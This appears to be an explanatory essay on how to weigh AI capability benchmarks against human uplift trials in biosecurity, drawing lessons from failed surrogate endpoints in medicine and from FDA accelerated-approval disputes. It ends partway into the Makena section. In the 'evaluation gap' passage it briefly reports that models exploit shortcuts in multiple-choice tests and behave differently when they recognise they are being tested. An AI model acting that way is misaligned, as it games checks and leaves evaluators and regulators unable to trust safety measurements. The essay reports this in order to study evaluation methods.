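# When AI benchmark scores and human uplift trials disagree: lessons from surrogate endpoints in medicine

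## The dispute and the two kinds of evidence

Companies that build large AI models, and some governments, test those models for abilities that could help a person cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. They rely on automated tests of what a model can do alone and on experiments that measure what volunteers can do with the model. When these two kinds of evidence conflict, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision can determine whether a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because doctors often judge a drug by a laboratory measurement long before they know whether it helps patients.

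The two kinds of evidence already conflict in virology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices given the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time, including o3, did not complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet.

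*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes two interpretations of that trial. Some observers took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. If lack of hands-on skill is the obstacle, a higher virology score next year will mean little for safety. If weak models were the obstacle, the high score was an early warning, and the next trial may find uplift.

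### What each test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions on which software scores an AI model automatically. The virology example is the Virology Capabilities Test, 279 questions that virology experts developed and reviewed. Many of them require the model to read an image, so a developer may report only part of the test. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score on the 107 text-only questions. It also states that the test measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

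*ABC-Bench* (2026) goes beyond question answering, with multi-step tasks that combine biology with software work and require the model to use tools. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. But whether models beat experts depends a good deal on the choice of questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, every model fell short of the 42% median score of 19 PhD scientists.

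A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. "Uplift" is the difference between the two groups. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random, because if volunteers chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might all choose the model, and the difference could then come from their motivation or skill. The comparison group usually keeps internet access, so that the trial measures what the model adds to what anyone can already look up.

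Uplift trials can give very different results depending on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. Those with AI got about 17% right, against 5% for those with the internet alone, and their average score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is reported with an odds-ratio interval, so the raw percentages are a safer guide to the size of the effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this trial with the laboratory one and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

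Neither kind of test measures the event that worries regulators. Researchers cannot legally or ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cautions that performance on these proxy tasks does not always predict what happens in real situations. Trials come closer to those situations than benchmarks do because they involve people, but they are still an indirect measure.

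### Why benchmarks are quick and trials are slow

Once experts have written a benchmark, a developer can run the same questions on every new model and compare the scores. An uplift trial needs recruits, supervision and often a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues' study needed eight weeks. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials or were running one. One expert contrasted an uplift trial, which would need a new group of people to test another model, with "a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

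Changes over time also complicate uplift trials. The company that provides a model may change it during a trial, sometimes without notice, so that early and late participants in effect use different products. People also get better at using AI. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study on the same group six months later would not be a clean comparison, because participants would be more familiar with the tools. An uplift trial measures one model with one group at one time, and the developer may have replaced that model by the time the researchers publish.

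Benchmarks are fast, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or danger afterwards. Models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, and they increasingly recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Tests can also underestimate a model, because testers may fail to draw out everything it can do. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that researchers and policymakers talk past each other about benchmarks, because a benchmark can guide research progress without certifying that a system is ready for real-world use.

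The missing ingredient is often the user. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, went back to a randomized trial of medical advice. Given complete, doctor-written descriptions, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. When members of the public consulted the models, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without AI. The researchers then traced where the accuracy went:

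| Test conditions | Correct conditions named |
|---|---|
| Doctor-written question, single exchange | 95% |
| Patient-written question, single exchange | 83% |
| Patient-written question, back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| Real users, who make the final decision themselves | 34% |

A better benchmark could reproduce the second and third conditions but not the last one, because that drop depends on what people do with the advice. Raman and colleagues caution that the figures come from a single case and may not hold elsewhere.

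### Why people compare benchmarks with surrogate endpoints

Blood pressure is a familiar example of this problem in medicine. Doctors prescribe blood pressure pills mainly to prevent strokes and heart attacks. To test whether a pill does this, researchers might have to follow thousands of patients for years, while a blood pressure reading takes a minute. The reading is a surrogate endpoint, a marker that researchers measure in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about. Strokes and heart attacks are part of the clinical outcome, which covers how patients feel and function and whether they survive.

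A good surrogate saves time and money. However, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) points out that a treatment may improve a poor surrogate and still harm the patient. In the best-known case, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

People compare benchmarks with surrogates because both are early, convenient measurements that stand in for something slow, costly or dangerous to observe, and both have to be shown to work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes directly from medicine the condition that a proxy supports claims about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population of interest. In the virology dispute, that population might be novices with bad intentions, while the questions come from experts and use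 experts' vocabulary. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) borrows the medical statistics as well, to ask when a company may release a change to a commercial AI product on automated scores alone. The comparison is also useful because drug regulators have a long record of decisions made on surrogates, including ones they later had to revisit, and AI regulators have almost none.

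### What a null result means

A null result is a trial result with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Readers often take it to mean there is no difference, which is a much stronger claim.

Suppose researchers assign 100 novices to work with an AI model and 100 to work with the internet alone. Fifteen people in the AI group and 10 in the internet group finish the task. The model seems to have helped by five percentage points, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size between groups this small. The researchers therefore calculate a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Here the usual 95% interval runs from about four points worse with AI to about 14 points better. Because that range includes zero, the researchers report a null result. But the trial has ruled out very little, since the range also includes a 14-point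 gain, which would more than double the success rate.

Power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. If AI doubled the success rate in this example, from 10% to 20%, a trial of 200 people would have roughly a 50% chance of detecting it. If AI raised the rate from 10% to 15%, the chance would fall to about 19%. Reaching 80% power, a common target, for this smaller effect would require nearly 700 people in each group. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. Small trials can still be informative if they record graded scores or partial progress instead of success or failure, or if the effect is very large.

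According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern demand for trials with adequate power and a plan registered in advance.

### Who decides now

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule or policy requires extra safeguards or restrictions. Most thresholds for advanced AI appear in the developers' own documents, commonly called frontier safety frameworks. Under these frameworks, the company takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated level.

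Whether a dispute can arise depends on the threshold's wording. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, xAI and the coding company Magic set thresholds as benchmark scores, so a null trial has no bearing on whether a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's "High" level depends on whether a model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Benchmark scores and uplift trials are both evidence on that question, so they can conflict.

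For now the developer usually settles the matter. In 2025 Anthropic's tests had not shown definitively that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the company released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. However, each company was judging its own product, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

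The frameworks don't bind developers very tightly either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

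Outside evaluators more often supply evidence than judge what it shows. For instance, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote the virology questions in OpenAI's model card, but OpenAI decided what the scores meant. As of December 2025, no standardised external audits checked whether developers kept to their frameworks.

Legislators have begun to change this. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that commits them to sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The California law also holds each company to its own framework, so it doesn't make a company's vague thresholds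 more precise.

International arrangements are voluntary. Sixteen developers promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks, and the G7 countries run a scheme for companies to report how they manage risk. Neither gives an international body the power to rule that a model has crossed a threshold. The EU comes closest, with binding law across its member states. A treaty adjudicator, a person or panel that governments appoint to make such rulings worldwide, is so far only a proposal.

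## Drugs that improved the marker and harmed the patient

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the marker improved but more patients died. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the trial in 1987 to test whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats would save the lives of heart attack survivors.

### Why the treatment seemed sure to work

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start early, in the ventricles (the heart's lower chambers), and often don't notice them. Survivors who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, usually from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood. An extra beat at the wrong moment can trigger fibrillation, so suppressing the extra beats looked like a direct way to prevent sudden death.

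Sudden death was common enough to make the idea attractive. The trial's registry record, Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reports more than 400,000 sudden deaths from coronary heart disease a year in the United States. Some 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, about half of them suddenly. Researchers had considered whether extra beats were only a sign of a badly damaged heart. Population studies indicated that the beats added to the risk independently of the damage, according to CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, an entry in a trials database at Washington University in St. Louis.

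In earlier trials, beta-blockers reduced deaths among survivors, but they affect the heart in many ways besides suppressing extra beats. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had found a significant benefit, and several had found no trend toward one. The registry record lists reasons to discount these trials. Most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The researchers may have chosen the wrong drugs or doses, and some participants may have stopped taking their pills.

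People raise much the same objections to a null uplift trial today, saying that it had too few participants or the wrong ones, or that the participants used the model poorly. The objections to the heart trials were reasonable and justified a better trial, but they did not show that the drugs worked.

The institute started with a pilot study in 1982, in which 500 patients took one of four drugs or a placebo. It tested whether researchers could recruit such patients, find drugs that safely suppressed the beats for a year, adjust doses using portable heart monitors, and keep people on treatment. The results were encouraging. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) notes that more than 70% of patients who started the follow-up phase on encainide, flecainide or moricizine were still taking the drug at the end. The researchers left the fourth drug, imipramine,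 out of the main trial.

According to its registry record, the pilot could not show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. If the researchers divided the patients evenly, each group had about 100 people, as in the earlier example of the novices. Groups of that size would usually have been too small to reveal that a drug raised the death rate by half. The case for the full trial therefore rested on evidence that the marker had improved and that patients had kept taking their pills.

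### A trial of patients whose marker had already improved

Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a plan to randomise 4,400. Patients could join if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. Those more than 90 days past their heart attack also had to have a weakened heart that pumped out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber at each beat. The investigators excluded people whose arrhythmia made them faint or nearly faint (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 2010). The remaining patients had few symptoms or none, so the main reason to treat them was to prevent a later death.

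Patients first went through a run-in period, during which they and their doctors knew which drug they were taking. Doctors tried the drugs and adjusted the doses to bring the arrhythmia under control, which meant a cut on the monitor of 80% in extra beats or 90% in short runs of rapid beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in, and a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomised only these patients, either to the active drug or to a placebo, and from then on neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

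This design was an unusually favourable test of the surrogate, because the investigators randomised only patients whose marker had already improved. If the treated patients did no better than the others, the reason could not be that the drugs had failed to suppress the beats.

### What happened to the patients

In April 1989, after an average of ten months' follow-up, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on either drug (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). That is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk was 3.6 for deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent.

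A few more cases came in before the final analysis, and NEJM Journal Watch (1991), which summarises new research for doctors, gives the totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The causes were as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
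| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the deaths from other heart causes followed a new heart attack in which the patient went into shock, with 11 such deaths on the drugs and three on placebo. Non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks, did not differ between the groups, so a doctor watching living patients would have seen nothing unusual.

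Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the existing pharmaceutical databases on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and contained no indication of such a serious effect. Some deaths are always expected among heart patients, so without a randomised comparison group it is hard to tell which ones a drug caused.

Pratt and Moye also found the rate of arrhythmic death in the placebo group unusually low, about the same as in earlier studies of survivors who had no ventricular arrhythmia at all. The run-in may be part of the reason, since a heart whose rhythm a drug can easily control may be healthier to begin with. Whatever the cause, it would have misled anyone who worked without a placebo group. The death rate on the drugs, 7.7% in ten months, is close to the 8 to 15% a year that doctors expected among recent survivors in general.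 If the investigators had given everyone the drugs and compared the deaths with that historical figure, they could easily have concluded that the treatment was harmless. (The comparison is rough, because some patients joined long after their heart attack, when the risk is lower.)

The investigators continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a modified trial. They recruited patients at higher risk, allowed a higher dose, and gave some patients a placebo during the run-in as well. In the original design, a patient who died during the run-in never reached randomisation, so the death did not count in the comparison. With a placebo group from the start, the investigators could see that patients on moricizine had an excess of cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) gives two reasons for ending the trial early, which are these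 excess deaths and the fact that the drug had little chance of showing a long-term survival benefit.

### What the drugs did to the heart

In 1991 the investigators still did not know how the drugs had killed people. Researchers have since put together an explanation that starts with how the drugs work. Flecainide blocks sodium channels, the pores through which an electrical signal spreads through heart muscle, and so it slows the signal down. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in injured or scarred muscle, the signal can slow unevenly and different areas can recover at different times. A signal can then travel around a damaged patch and re-enter muscle that is ready to fire again, starting a self-sustaining loop.

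The danger seems to be greatest while part of the heart is short of blood. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, reports that in dogs with a freshly blocked artery, the drug provoked dangerous rhythms, generally ventricular fibrillation, at blood concentrations that doctors use in patients. Dogs with a healed heart attack developed abnormal rhythms only at concentrations about 20 times higher, and those rhythms were generally more organised.

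The human data fit this account. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites a subgroup analysis of CAST in which the relative risk of death on the drugs was 8.7 after a non-Q-wave heart attack, a type that often leaves living muscle with a poor blood supply, and 1.7 after a Q-wave attack. Another analysis added up angina, non-fatal heart attacks and sudden deaths, all of which can result from a shortage of blood to the heart. The totals were nearly the same, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were deaths, against 17 on placebo. The drugs apparently made survivable episodes fatal without causing more episodes.

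The property that suppressed the extra beats probably also killed patients. A heart monitor would show the benefit on an ordinary day, but the harm would come weeks or months later, when an artery became blocked.

Cardiologists still disagree about which patients the CAST result applies to. In 1989 the investigators wrote that they did not know whether it applied to patients unlike those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that CAST justified the boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. It argues that doctors then wrongly extended the warning to many other heart conditions. Tsiachris and colleagues agree, and cite an observational study of patients with stable coronary disease in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died over about three years, compared with 19.3% of those on alternative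 drugs. However, doctors chose which drug each patient received in that study, and may have given flecainide to healthier patients. Tsiachris and colleagues recognise this problem and call for randomised trials. The reassuring database of 3,000 patients before CAST also had no randomised comparison.

### Four treatments that failed for other reasons

Torcetrapib was a drug for raising HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers randomised 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to torcetrapib plus a statin (a standard cholesterol-lowering drug) or to the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72%, and their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. But they had major cardiovascular events at a 25% higher rate than patients on the statin alone, and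 died at a 58% higher rate (hazard ratios of 1.25 and 1.58). The trade publication MDedge reported 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it at the interim analysis that led Pfizer, the manufacturer, to stop the trial. The researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, according to NEJM Journal Watch, but stopped after a median of 550 days.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which at first seemed to explain part of the excess. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. Another possible cause was aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, which rose in patients on the drug. The investigators did not settle on a cause.

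Genetics later provided a separate reason to doubt HDL as a marker. People inherit gene variants by chance, so a variant that raises HDL and does nothing else works rather like a randomised trial that begins at conception. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied one such variant, which about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers have more HDL, and the researchers expected this to lower their odds of a heart attack by 13%. The observed odds ratio was 0.99, virtually no difference, though the confidence interval (0.88 to 1.11) only just excludes the predicted 0.87. A score combining 14 common HDL variants did not predict heart attacks either, but its confidence interval was much wider. Voight and colleagues concluded that some ways of raising HDL do not seem to lower the risk of a heart attack.

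People with chronic kidney disease often become anaemic because their kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Epoetin alfa is a manufactured version of the hormone. Observational studies and small trials had linked haemoglobin levels above 12 grams per decilitre with fewer cardiovascular complications, so doctors hoped that aiming for near-normal levels would protect patients' hearts. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) tested this in 1,432 patients, all assigned to receive the drug, with a haemoglobin target of 13.5 in one group and 11.3 in the other.

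The higher-target group had 125 deaths, heart attacks, strokes or hospital stays for heart failure, and the lower-target group had 97, a hazard ratio of 1.34. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups. The patients aiming for 13.5 reached an average of only 12.6, on nearly twice the weekly dose of the other group. The harm may therefore have come from the extra drug rather than the extra haemoglobin, but the trial could not separate the two. The observational studies may also have reversed cause and effect, since healthier patients find it easier to keep their haemoglobin up.

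This is weaker evidence than CAST. The confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 1.74, so the true increase could be very small, and 38% of patients left the trial early without having had an event. Other trials also suggest harm, though. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006) compared similar targets in 603 patients, and Singh and colleagues note that more patients with the higher target later needed dialysis.

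In type 2 diabetes the usual marker is glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Population studies had found that each additional percentage point was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes Study Group, 2008) reports a trial that randomised 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk to a target below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any combination of drugs to reach the target. The intensive group reached a median of 6.4%, against 7.5% in the standard group.

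The main outcome combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It occurred in 352 patients on intensive treatment and 371 on standard treatment, a difference that slightly favoured intensive treatment but was not statistically significant. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common with intensive treatment (3.6% of patients, compared with 4.6% on standard treatment), but cardiovascular deaths were more common (2.6%, compared with 1.8%). Deaths from any cause numbered 257 in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, about one extra death for every 95 people treated for three and a half years. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

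The investigators could not say what had caused the deaths. Patients on intensive treatment took more drugs, gained more weight and had dangerously low blood sugar about three times as often. But according to NEJM Journal Watch, a later analysis attributed few of the deaths to low blood sugar. Patients can reach a blood sugar target in many ways, and a trial that compares two targets can't show which of those ways was dangerous.

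Sodium fluoride increases bone density, and doctors hoped it would prevent fractures in older women with osteoporosis. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues revisited a four-year trial in which 202 women took either fluoride or a placebo, all with extra calcium. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures against 136 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain, and 72 fractures elsewhere against 24, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Only 135 of the 202 women completed the trial, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

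The new bone was probably weaker than ordinary bone. Fluoride added to the spongy bone inside the vertebrae, but density in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone, fell by 4%. Density is a reasonable guide to strength in untreated people, but the drug changed that relationship. Similarly, training a model on a benchmark's test questions can raise its score while making the score a less reliable guide to the model's ability.

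### How a marker can mislead

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified failures of this kind in a 1996 paper that asked whether surrogate endpoints were misleading doctors. DeMets was still teaching from it in 2023. In his lecture slides, *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, he says a surrogate must predict the clinical outcome and capture all of the treatment's effects on that outcome. The drug cases show that the second condition is much harder to meet. Extra heartbeats and high blood sugar both predicted death, but neither captured all the ways the drugs affected patients' risk of dying.

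A marker can fail as a surrogate because it is not on the causal path to the outcome. The disease, or something else about the patient, affects both the marker and the outcome, so the two move together in population studies. Changing the marker then does nothing for the patient, just as cooling a thermometer's bulb lowers the reading without lowering the fever. Given the genetic results, HDL cholesterol is the most likely example here.

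A marker can also lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. Sudden death after a heart attack has many possible causes, including a newly blocked artery, and a drug that removes extra heartbeats leaves the other causes in place. Such a drug helps less than expected but need not do any harm. This is probably the closest parallel to the virology dispute, if a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back.

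Fleming and DeMets also describe a further explanation needed for the deaths in these trials, which is that a treatment can affect the patient by a route that the marker does not measure. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone may be an example. The sodium-channel block in CAST is a clearer one, because it made the heart more vulnerable to a loss of blood supply while the monitor showed a steadier rhythm. A drug can also help patients by such a route without changing the marker.

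The categories overlap. Torcetrapib probably failed both because improving the marker did not protect patients and because a side effect harmed them. The investigators in the haemoglobin and blood sugar trials could not settle on a single explanation. The categories are easiest to apply after a trial has measured the outcome. Before that, the researchers in each case had a plausible biological rationale and a marker that had improved.

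Surrogates save time and money, and they often show a treatment's effect more clearly. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming observe in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many factors besides the treatment affect outcomes such as survival, which makes the treatment's effect on them smaller and harder to detect. A marker may respond more strongly to the drug, but the stronger response may also be a sign that the marker measures something narrower than the patient's health.

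### Markers that held up

Some surrogates have proved reliable, and one of the best is viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. HIV causes AIDS by destroying immune cells, so a drug that stops the virus from multiplying acts on the cause of the disease, and viral load measures that cause almost directly. In trials during the 1990s, drugs that suppressed the virus more fully also prevented more illness and death. This held for drugs that attack the virus at different stages of its life cycle.

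The CD4 count, the number of immune cells of the kind HIV destroys, also strongly predicts how patients will fare, but it was a less dependable guide to the effect of a treatment. In the Concorde trial, reported in 1994, people who started the drug zidovudine early had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but they did not survive longer over three years.

Blood pressure is trusted as a surrogate endpoint mainly because several classes of drug that lower it in different ways also prevent strokes. Diuretics, for example, remove salt and water from the body, while calcium channel blockers relax the arteries. These drugs are unlikely to all share some other hidden benefit, so the fall in pressure is the best explanation. This kind of record, in which effects on the marker predict effects on the outcome across many separate trials, is called trial-level surrogacy, and a single drug can't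 establish it.

Both trials and genetics support LDL cholesterol as a cause of heart attacks. Voight and colleagues used LDL to check that their genetic method worked. Of ten gene variants that raise LDL, nine also raised the risk of a heart attack, and a combined score of 13 variants gave an odds ratio of 2.13 for each standard deviation increase in LDL. Population studies had suggested 1.54. The same method, applied to the same groups of patients, did not support HDL cholesterol as a cause of heart attacks.

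Even a well-supported marker is reliable only for certain outcomes and certain treatments. DeMets warns in his slides that a surrogate may correlate with one clinical endpoint but not others. Blood pressure, for example, predicts strokes better than it predicts heart failure. In 2000, researchers running a large US trial stopped giving patients the blood pressure drug doxazosin because they were developing heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older diuretic, although blood pressure differed little between the groups. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by a quarter, which should have prevented heart attacks based on the evidence for LDL, but patients taking it had more heart attacks and more deaths.

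## How drug regulators ruled when later trials disagreed

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes lets a company sell a drug because it improves a marker, on condition that a later trial tests whether patients benefit. When the later trial fails to show a benefit, the company usually gives up the approval. A few companies have fought to keep theirs, and the public records of those disputes show how the FDA weighs a promising marker against a trial that found no benefit.

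### How accelerated approval works

The pathway came out of the AIDS crisis. In the late 1980s many people with HIV were dying before a trial could show whether a drug prolonged life, and activists pressed the FDA to release promising drugs earlier. In 1991 the agency approved the HIV drug didanosine largely because it raised patients' CD4 counts. In December 1992 it issued regulations that allowed similar approvals of drugs for other serious or life-threatening illnesses. Congress put the pathway into law in 1997 and broadened it somewhat in 2012.

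The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) set out the legal test for accelerated approval. The drug must treat a serious condition and generally offer an advantage over existing treatments. As with ordinary approval, the company needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the marker. Ordinary approval requires the marker to be validated, as blood pressure is for strokes, whereas accelerated approval only requires it to be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. Accelerated approval can also rest on what the FDA calls an intermediate clinical endpoint, an early effect on the patient, such as a longer pregnancy, that may predict a more important one, such as a healthier baby.

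In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the expected benefit is real. The law allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw the approval if that trial fails to verify the benefit, if other evidence indicates that the drug is not safe or effective, or if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

Until the end of 2022, a company could ask for a public hearing before the FDA withdrew a drug's approval. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research argued for withdrawal, the company argued against it, and a panel of outside experts voted on the questions in dispute. The votes were advisory, and the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, made the decision.

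Since Congress changed the rules in December 2022, the FDA has been able to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally expect such a trial to have started enrolling patients. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and failing to pursue it diligently is itself a violation of the law. Congress also replaced the hearing on withdrawing an approval with a shorter procedure. The company receives a notice with reasons, can meet the Commissioner or a deputy, and can appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an expert panel if none has yet considered the issue.

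### Avastin and breast cancer

Genentech's drug Avastin (bevacizumab) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. It was already on sale for other cancers when researchers tested it in 722 women with metastatic breast cancer in the E2100 trial. All the women received the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, and half also received Avastin. The marker was progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. Avastin lengthened median progression-free survival by about five and a half months, but the women who received it lived less than two months longer than the others, a difference that chance could explain.

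An FDA panel voted 5 to 4 against approving Avastin for breast cancer in December 2007, but the agency granted accelerated approval two months later. Genentech then submitted two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, which combined Avastin with other chemotherapy drugs. Both found a statistically significant delay in tumour growth, but a much shorter one than in the earlier E2100 trial. By the FDA's analysis, the delay was less than a month in AVADO and between one and three months in RIBBON-1, depending on the chemotherapy. Neither trial found that women given Avastin lived longer. In July 2010 a panel voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer use from the label, and in December the FDA's drug centre proposed to do so. Genentech asked for a hearing, which was held in June 2011.

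Genentech argued that both trials had met their stated goal of delaying tumour growth. It attributed the smaller effect to the choice of chemotherapy and said Avastin worked best with paclitaxel. The company proposed to keep the approval for that combination while it ran another trial, which would also test whether a blood protein could identify the women who benefited most. The drug centre replied that the large effect in E2100 had not recurred, and that Genentech had no good evidence that paclitaxel explained it. Avastin also raised the risk of severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestine.

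The panel voted 6 to 0 against Genentech on every question. In November 2011 the Commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the breast cancer approval. She found that the drug delayed tumour growth too little to justify its risks, and she found no evidence that women taking it lived longer or felt better. She treated the paclitaxel argument as a hypothesis that Genentech was free to test, but would not keep the approval in place in the meantime. The ruling came 11 months after the drug centre's proposal and three years and nine months after the approval.

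Genentech ran the trial, called MERiDiAN. Adding Avastin to paclitaxel delayed tumour growth by about two months, and the blood protein did not identify the women who benefited. So Avastin may have worked slightly better with paclitaxel than with some other chemotherapy drugs, but the trial did not reproduce the earlier delay of five and a half months.

European regulators weighed the same trials differently. In December 2010, the month of the drug centre's proposal, the European Medicines Agency decided that the benefits of Avastin with paclitaxel still outweighed the risks. American doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers.

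According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

### Makena and preterm birth

Makena is a weekly injection of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic hormone. Doctors gave it to women who had previously gone into labour and given birth before 37 weeks, hoping to prevent another preterm birth. Babies born early are more likely to die or have serious complications, and the risk is much greater at 28 weeks than at 36.

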